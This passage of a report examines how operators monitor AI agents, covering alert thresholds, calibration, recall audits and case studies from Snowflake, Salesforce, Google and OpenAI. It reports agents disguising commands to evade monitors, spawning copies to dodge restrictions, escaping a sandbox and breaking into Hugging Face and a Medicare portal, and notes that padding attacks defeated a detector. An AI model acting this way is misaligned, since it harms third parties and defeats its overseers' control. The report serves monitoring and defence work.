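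The threshold may also fail on new kinds of work. Abbasi and colleagues set thresholds to catch 80% of the attacks in their training data. A detector based on the sequence of tool calls caught 68% of the attacks in the test data, even though both sets came from the same benchmark. Another, based on embeddings, caught 80% on familiar work, but 35% when its training data left out banking and 62% when it left out email.

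### Weighing the costs

Neither method considers what a missed deviation costs. Let *r* be the cost of reviewing a false alert, *m* the cost of missing a deviation, and *p* the probability that a session contains one. Raising an alert costs (1 − *p*) × *r* on average, and not raising one costs *p* × *m*. An alert is worthwhile when:

(1 − *p*) × *r* < *p* × *m*, or equivalently *p* > *r* / (*r* + *m*)

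If a review costs $20 including overheads and a missed deviation costs $20,000, the operator should raise an alert whenever the probability of a deviation exceeds 20 / 20,020, or about 0.1%. Near this threshold, 999 out of 1,000 alerts are false, but they are still worth raising. Each day, the monitor with 1,000 false alerts costs $20,000 in wasted reviews but prevents $190,000 in losses.

The calculation assumes that a review prevents the whole loss. If the agent has usually done half the damage by the time of the review, a true alert saves only $10,000 and the threshold rises to 0.2%.

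It also assumes that reviewers stay alert. Reviewing 1,000 alerts a day at 4 minutes each takes 67 hours, which would occupy more than eight people. Each would read over 100 alerts a day and find about one real deviation. Axelsson cites research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships suggesting that most people have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. He found no such experiments in computer security. He also mentions old advice to burglars to break in while a building is in normal use, because staff who are used to false alarms may ignore a real one. If reviewers dismiss half the real alerts out of habit, the monitor's effective recall falls from 95% to 47.5%.

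### Turning scores into probabilities

The cost rule works only with a calibrated score. A score is calibrated if, among sessions that score 0.1%, about one in 1,000 contains a deviation. Z-scores and reconstruction errors are not probabilities, and a classifier's output usually reflects the mix of cases in its training data.

If only the base rate differs between training and use, the operator can correct for it with odds, the probability of a deviation divided by the probability of a normal session:

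real odds = classifier's odds × (real base odds / training base odds)

Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of normal and deviating sessions gives a session a 90% probability of deviation, or odds of 9 to 1. If one session in 10,000 deviates, the real odds are about 9 × 0.0001, or 0.0009. The real probability is therefore about 0.09%, just below the 0.1% threshold.

The operator can check calibration by grouping past sessions by score and comparing each group's average score with the share that reviewers confirmed as deviations. This takes a lot of data when probabilities are low. Among 10,000 sessions that each have a 0.1% probability, the expected number of deviations is 10, but the actual number typically varies by about 3 either way by chance. If reviewers only see flagged sessions, the operator can't check scores below the threshold.

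Correcting for the base rate doesn't help when the agents' work changes. Advani's detectors relied on vocabulary specific to airline or retail customer service, and their AUC fell to at most about 0.69 when detectors from one domain were used in the other. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain, the AUC rose to between 0.79 and 0.83.

### 610 flagged sessions at Snowflake

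Snowflake, a cloud data company, has published one of the few counts of what reviewers found behind a monitor's alerts. Its detector looks for dangerous activity in agents' traces, mainly people using agents for cyberattacks. Reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions from inside the company:

| Reviewers' verdict | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 21 |
| Candidate detection | 2 |
| More context needed | 26 |
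| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 |

Precision was therefore 3.4%, or 8.0% if all 28 undecided sessions turn out to be true positives. Most flagged sessions contained legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as defensive security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. Snowflake found that the detector's confidence was a poor substitute for knowing who had authorised the work.

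The review can't measure recall, because everything the reviewers read had already triggered an alert. Recall could be 100% if the detector missed no real cases, or 10% if it missed 189. Snowflake doesn't say how many sessions the detector examined, so readers can't calculate a false-positive rate. The company says the figures don't represent accuracy in production.

The monitoring vendor Codenotary announced in June 2026 that its product was monitoring more than 3 million agent interactions a day and that about 7% of them, or 210,000, triggered a detection. Codenotary calls these events "potentially unsafe or non-compliant" but doesn't report how many actually were. Reviewing them all at 4 minutes each would take 14,000 hours a day. The detections include excessive token use and abnormal retries as well as leaked passwords, so many of them may involve wasted money but no security risk.

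Codenotary also doesn't define an interaction. If an interaction is one tool call, and detections are independent, a session with 20 calls has a 77% chance of triggering at least one detection. By July the company was claiming more than 5 million interactions a day, according to *Codenotary launches AgentMon 3 for AI agent security* (Salivio, 2026).

An alert rate of 7% could mean that agents often misbehave or that the thresholds are too low. A small number of alerts is also ambiguous. *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* reports that Salesforce's monitor reduces 1.8 million prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts, but that count alone doesn't show how many deviations the monitor misses.

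### Fewer alerts for the reviewer

A second stage can examine alerts before they reach a person. In another account of its monitoring, Snowflake describes a cheap model that screens every trace and a stronger one that reassesses the flagged traces with more context, such as the user's role and permissions. During a three-week trial with the company's security testers, the system initially found risky activity by every participant, but it raised no alerts after taking their authorisation into account.

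A second stage also dismisses real cases, as Canale's did. If it removed the same shares here (90% of false alerts and 31% to 44% of real ones), the 1,000 false alerts a day would fall to 100, and the 9.5 real ones to between 5.3 and 6.6. Precision would rise from 0.9% to 5% or 6%. But the company would save $18,000 a day on reviews and lose between $59,000 and $84,000 by missing more deviations. At these costs, the second stage saves money overall only if it dismisses fewer than about one in ten real cases. A second stage may still be better than reviewers who have stopped reading the alerts. It could also rank the alerts without dismissing any, so reviewers read the most serious ones first.

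The operator can also wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every signal is too expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. Suppose the operator acts only when two independent checks, each with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, both flag a session. This leaves 9 true alerts and 10 false ones a day, a precision of 47%. Real checks are rarely independent, as with Salesforce's three levels, so the gain would be smaller. Waiting also lengthens the delay before the operator acts.

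Grouping related alerts reduces the reviewer's work without discarding evidence. If an agent retries a blocked call 40 times, the monitor can combine the 40 alerts into one case. The operator should then count precision in cases. Suppose one attack triggers 50 alerts and 50 harmless sessions trigger one each. Precision is 50% when counted in alerts but only about 2% when counted in cases, because one of the 51 cases is real. Grouping can hide a new attack inside a case that a reviewer has already closed, so a new recipient or a much larger number of records should reopen the case.

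Thresholds can also depend on how much harm an action could do. With reviews at $20, the cost rule gives:

| Possible harm | Cost of a miss | Raise an alert above |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund | $200 | 9% |
| Leaked customer records | $20,000 | 0.1% |
| Deleted production database | $2 million | 0.001% |

If one in 10,000 attempts to delete a database is a deviation, even an attempt that looks entirely normal exceeds the last threshold. Every deletion should then require a person's approval, whatever its score.

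Reviewers' verdicts help recalibrate the score and suppress alerts on work that reviewers repeatedly find harmless. Snowflake requires a written reason for every verdict and doesn't let anyone overwrite earlier verdicts. However, the verdicts cover only what the monitor flagged, so a detector retrained on them may learn to avoid its old false alarms but learns nothing about the deviations it missed. Suppression rules should expire, because an attacker may later use the same pattern.

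### Looking for what the monitor missed

The operator can estimate recall by staging deviations. If it stages 50 and the monitor flags 40, recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 66% to 90%. Mixing the staged cases into the normal queue without telling the reviewers also tests whether they dismiss real alerts.

Planted tests measure recall only for deviations similar to those planted. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the text that carried each attack, their combined detector's recall fell from 77% to 3%. They didn't check whether the longer attacks would still have fooled an agent, but an operator who had planted only short attacks would not have detected this drop in recall.

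Random audits of unflagged sessions can find types of deviation that nobody thought to plant, but missed deviations are so rare that the audits need large samples. If reviewers check *n* random sessions and find no deviations, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean sessions the limit is 0.3%, which would still allow almost 300 missed deviations among 99,000 unflagged sessions a day. To show that the monitor misses fewer than ten a day, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 sessions, or 1,000 a day for a month, and find no deviations.

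An audit is more efficient if reviewers check a larger share of the sessions just below the threshold. For example, they could read 10% of the 1,000 highest-scoring unflagged sessions and 0.1% of the rest. To estimate the total number of missed deviations, they would count each one found in the high-scoring group as 10 and each one found in the rest as 1,000. This estimate is correct on average, but a single deviation found among the low scores adds 1,000 to it.

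Language models can audit far more traces than people can. Snowflake had three models independently review every trace in its evaluation, including those its system had judged harmless. It sent the disagreements to human reviewers, so any deviation that all three models overlooked would never have reached a person. In a control group of about 12,000 traces from engineers, the system flagged three people. In the one real case, an agent had shut down a process for every user of a cloud workspace. Snowflake doesn't say whether the three models found anything the system had missed.

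Reports from people who don't use the monitor provide another check on its recall. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI says its monitor for internal coding agents flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, as well as others that nobody had reported. This is weaker evidence if there were few reports. With only ten, the monitor's true recall could still be as low as 74%. Employees also tend to report what is easy to notice, so recall for subtler deviations may be lower.

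Some deviations leave evidence outside the trace. For example, comparing refunds with orders each night would reveal the support agent's refund to the wrong customer. If an error found this way raised no alert, it is a confirmed miss, and the operator can add it to the planted tests.

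## What have deployed monitors achieved?

Companies that monitor AI agents usually publish alert counts, response times or worked examples instead of recall and false-positive rates. Snowflake is unusual in publishing a count of confirmed cases. Salesforce, Google and OpenAI have described their monitors in some detail. Two incidents in 2026 also showed how long OpenAI took to notice that its agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

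### Fewer than 30 alerts at Salesforce

Salesforce's customers build their own agents on a platform called Agentforce. Salesforce security data scientists Matt Rittinghouse and Millie Huang described the platform's monitor in a March 2026 talk, *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, which is on YouTube. According to second-hand notes written from a transcript, the monitor covers 55,000 customer organisations, more than 12,000 active agents a day and about 1.8 million prompts a day.

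The prompts are customers' data, so the monitor can't read them and relies on what the agents do. Some signals measure how much data an agent reads, such as database calls per session and the share of the available data it retrieves. Others measure how unusual or sensitive the data is, such as whether a field contains personal information and how often agents normally read it. The monitor scores each session by how many standard deviations it differs from the histories of the user, the agent and the organisation.

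The team also tried a signal for the complexity of database queries, expecting attackers to write complicated ones. It dropped the signal because the agents write the queries, so complexity mostly reflected how each agent was designed. Simple counts of calls and of reads from sensitive fields worked better. The team also stopped combining several tables of metadata, which cut the model's retraining time by two-thirds.

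Salesforce's logs initially recorded what had happened but not which user or agent had caused it, so the monitor couldn't compare a session with that user's or agent's history. Investigators also couldn't tell a busy user from a hijacked agent. Engineers had to change the logs to fix this.

Fewer than 30 alerts a day from 1.8 million prompts is less than one alert per 60,000 prompts, but the monitor scores sessions. If sessions average ten prompts, there are 180,000 sessions a day and less than one alert per 6,000 sessions. The speakers recommended tuning a detector to produce the desired number of alerts, so the count may partly reflect how many alerts the staff can investigate.

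The monitor could raise 30 alerts a day with almost any recall. If one session in 1,000 contained a deviation, there would be 180 deviations a day, and the monitor could catch at most 17% of them. At one in 10,000, there would be 18, and it could catch them all. Its precision is also unknown, because the team was still working on a way to record whether past alerts had been correct.

Salesforce planned to stage attacks in a controlled environment and tune the monitor on them. If the company kept some attacks out of the tuning, it could use them to estimate recall, at least for the staged types. It would let the monitor end sessions or revoke access automatically only after this exercise.

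Automatic containment would also require faster scoring than the monitor's daily batches, which take 12 to 24 hours. The team planned to keep the baselines in a fast cache and score sessions while they were running.

Alerts about a new agent are also noisy for roughly its first 14 days. The speakers advised warning analysts about this, because many false alarms on the first day could destroy their trust in the monitor. For an agent built for a two-week sales campaign, alerts would be noisy for the whole campaign.

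### Google's layers

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection combines statistics with a language-model judge. A statistical pass that takes little compute scans all traffic for unusual sessions, and a reasoning model then examines those sessions in depth. If necessary, a further analysis covers individual tool calls and the history of their arguments.

Help Net Security's *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives the example of an inventory agent. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its listing tool repeatedly, each time from a different starting point, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. These calls cause no errors and break no explicit policy.

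The statistical pass flags the session because it contains many repetitive calls. The reasoning model reads the exchange and concludes that the user is systematically copying the catalogue. It reports a critical finding with a probability of 95% and suggests measures such as limiting how often the user can call the tool.

This example shows how the system is supposed to work, but not how accurate it is or whether the 95% is calibrated. An employee doing a stocktake might produce the same calls, so the judge would need to know who the employee was and what they were allowed to do. Snowflake's reviewers found many false alarms of this kind.

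The statistical pass limits the recall of the whole system. If it picks out 80% of deviations and the reasoning model confirms 90% of those, overall recall is 72%. Even a perfect reasoning model couldn't raise it above 80%. The support agent's refund to the wrong customer would probably never reach the reasoning model, because all the counts were average.

Google Cloud calls this asynchronous analysis "near real-time" but gives no latency figure. Applications can retrieve findings and use them to block later tool calls, but findings may arrive too late. Suppose the agent needs 100 calls to cover a catalogue of 10,000 items, and each call takes two seconds. It would finish in 3 minutes and 20 seconds, so a finding that arrived after four minutes could not block any of those calls.

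Another limitation is that Google's monitor covers only some agents. Unlike Salesforce's monitor, it needs logs of the prompts and responses. The agent must also run on Google's platform, use its Python development kit and store its logs in the United States. Agents that don't meet these conditions are left off the list of those the service can monitor, and the operator has to switch on the analysis for each agent that is listed. An empty list of findings therefore doesn't show that the agents are behaving normally, because the service may not be monitoring them.

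Google presented the service at its Cloud Next conference in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*. In September it was still in private preview, and customers had to request access. Google was also developing a way for customers to describe their own anomalies in plain language and test the resulting detectors on past traffic. This would let operators count false alarms before switching a detector on.

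### OpenAI judges agents against a policy

In March 2026, OpenAI said it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic with GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model. The monitor reads the whole conversation, including tool calls and the agent's reasoning, and people review the more serious cases within 30 minutes. It has caught agents disguising commands to get past monitors, calling other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet.

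This monitor assesses whether behaviour is acceptable, while a baseline measures whether it is unusual. Such a monitor could therefore allow the travel agency's 40-record booking and flag an agent that has been reading too many records since its first day.

A judge that reads one trace at a time can miss gradual changes, though. Suppose the support agent starts giving refunds in 30% of sessions instead of 10%, each time with a plausible reason. The judge may approve every refund, while a simple count would reveal the change within days.

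A judge also needs no warm-up period. But if it uses the same model as the agent, it may share the agent's weaknesses, or cover for the agent if the model is scheming. An OpenAI researcher acknowledged this concern and said the company checks each trace several times with different monitors, including older models.

The 99.9% figure applies only to coding. In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI says its monitoring of agents' reasoning had focused on coding rather than research work. The attack came from a cybersecurity evaluation.

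### The alerts before the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into its systems while looking for ways to solve their evaluation tasks. OpenAI's report gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to an internal OpenAI service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the evaluation continue |
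| 5 July | Another alert follows an outage, and staff take the service offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt service |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert about its own systems and investigates |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
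| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

The alert came on 19 July, a latency of eight days if measured from 11 July. But it concerned later activity inside OpenAI, and staff discovered the connection to Hugging Face only when they investigated it. One could therefore count the attack as a miss rather than a late detection.

The alert on 27 June, by contrast, came one day after the agents gained administrator access and two weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. Staff correctly traced it to an evaluation in which agents were using the internal service as a message board, but decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. A more sensitive detector wouldn't have changed that decision. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signals, which Axios highlighted in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

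A behavioural baseline might not have helped either, because agents had been leaving each other messages on the service since 12 May. By July, a baseline learnt from the previous month's traces could have included those messages as normal behaviour.

Hugging Face contained the attack on 13 July by cutting off the agents' access, according to Dubach in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, but took another week to learn whose agents they were. After the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). The companies made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI reported stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

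Most of this timeline rests on OpenAI's own account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour, but only for the period from 7 to 13 July. All three alerts fell outside that period.

### OpenAI's expanded monitor

After the attack, OpenAI extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning and changed its rules for responding. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something worrying. If staff who receive an urgent alert can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, the company expects them to pause the activity. This rule would probably have required the staff who investigated the alert on 27 June to stop the evaluation, if OpenAI had treated the alert as urgent. Like AWS's containment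 target, these limits are measured only from the alert.

OpenAI described the monitor in a post on 29 October. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, small classifiers first check patterns in a model's internal activity. They flag cases liberally, and OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the cases they don't flag for further review. A language model then reads the recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the sequence of events.

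The random sample could help OpenAI estimate how many deviations the classifiers miss, since each one found in it represents about 20 overall. It is less useful for catching any particular deviation, which has only a 5% chance of being sampled. If a misbehaving agent produces 20 separate records that the classifiers pass, the sample has a 64% chance of including at least one.

OpenAI skips the classifiers for internal coding agents and the most advanced models' training runs, and has the language model check them directly. It does this at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory, so an agent that works for two hours in one turn without summarising could go unchecked for that long. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

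OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the recorded activity from July. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox (the isolated environment for the evaluation) and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

The replay is limited evidence because OpenAI had already studied the attack when it improved the monitor. It tests whether the monitor can catch a known case. The 30-minute figure also depends on which event counts as the escape. The agents first reached the internet on 8 July, but took control of the machine running their sandbox on 9 July.

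A live case in September is better evidence. A model in training exploited a misconfigured network setting to reach the internet. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going. But a company is more likely to publicise an incident it caught quickly, and a single success doesn't show how many incidents the monitor missed or how many false alarms it raised.

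### The Medicare portal

In June, another OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Published dates for the break-in differ by a day because it happened on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, according to documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The team found it while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) adds that the Hugging Face attack prompted the review. Without that attack, OpenAI might have taken even longer to notice the incident.

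OpenAI then waited until 10 September to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. It sent the message to a public inbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day. Staff read it about 36 hours later, and on 15 September they confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

The agency closed the portal 88 days after the break-in. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI found the incident, at least 29 between the finding and the email, and five between the email and the closure. A perfect detector would have removed only the first delay. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation and provide a detailed account, but later said it should have shared its preliminary findings earlier.

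The two incidents had very different delays:

| Delay | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| From break-in to OpenAI's alert or finding | 8 days | Up to 54 days |
| From alert or finding to attribution | 1 day | None reported |
| From attribution to informing the victim | Same day | At least 29 days |

The Australian public learned of the incident on 23 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it and said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. His office had learned of it only four days earlier, nine days after the news reached Services Australia's inbox.

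### A vendor's survey of security staff

Most companies have far fewer resources for monitoring than OpenAI. In November 2026, the security vendor Abnormal AI published a survey of 525 cybersecurity professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. IT Brew reports that 87% said behavioural baselining was mostly or fully in operation at their organisation, but 43.6% had difficulty defining normal behaviour for agents.

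These answers may be consistent, because many of the baselines are for people. About 76% of respondents said their organisation kept baselines for user sign-ins, compared with roughly half for AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*. But 72% said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour by software identities, a category that includes agents, than by people. That is hard to reconcile with the lower coverage of agents, and suggests that some respondents were overconfident.

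Just over half said that their organisation usually took at least four hours to investigate and fix an anomaly after detecting it. This figure covers all behavioural anomalies, including those unrelated to agents. At 50 records a minute, the support agent could export 12,000 records in four hours, unless somebody revoked its access during the investigation.

Abnormal AI sells behavioural monitoring, so it benefits if companies think they need more of it. One of the main findings of its survey was that 43% of respondents planned to make agents their largest investment in behavioural monitoring over the next two years. With a random sample of 525 people, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, but a survey can be much further off if the people who answer it are unusually interested in the topic. The answers are also self-assessments, and nobody checked them against the organisations'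 alerts.

Respondents most often named false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity as obstacles to wider use of behavioural baselines. One software company's security chief described AI activity that lasted only 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The security team may then see the network traffic but not which agent produced it, a problem similar to the one Salesforce's team had before it changed its logs.
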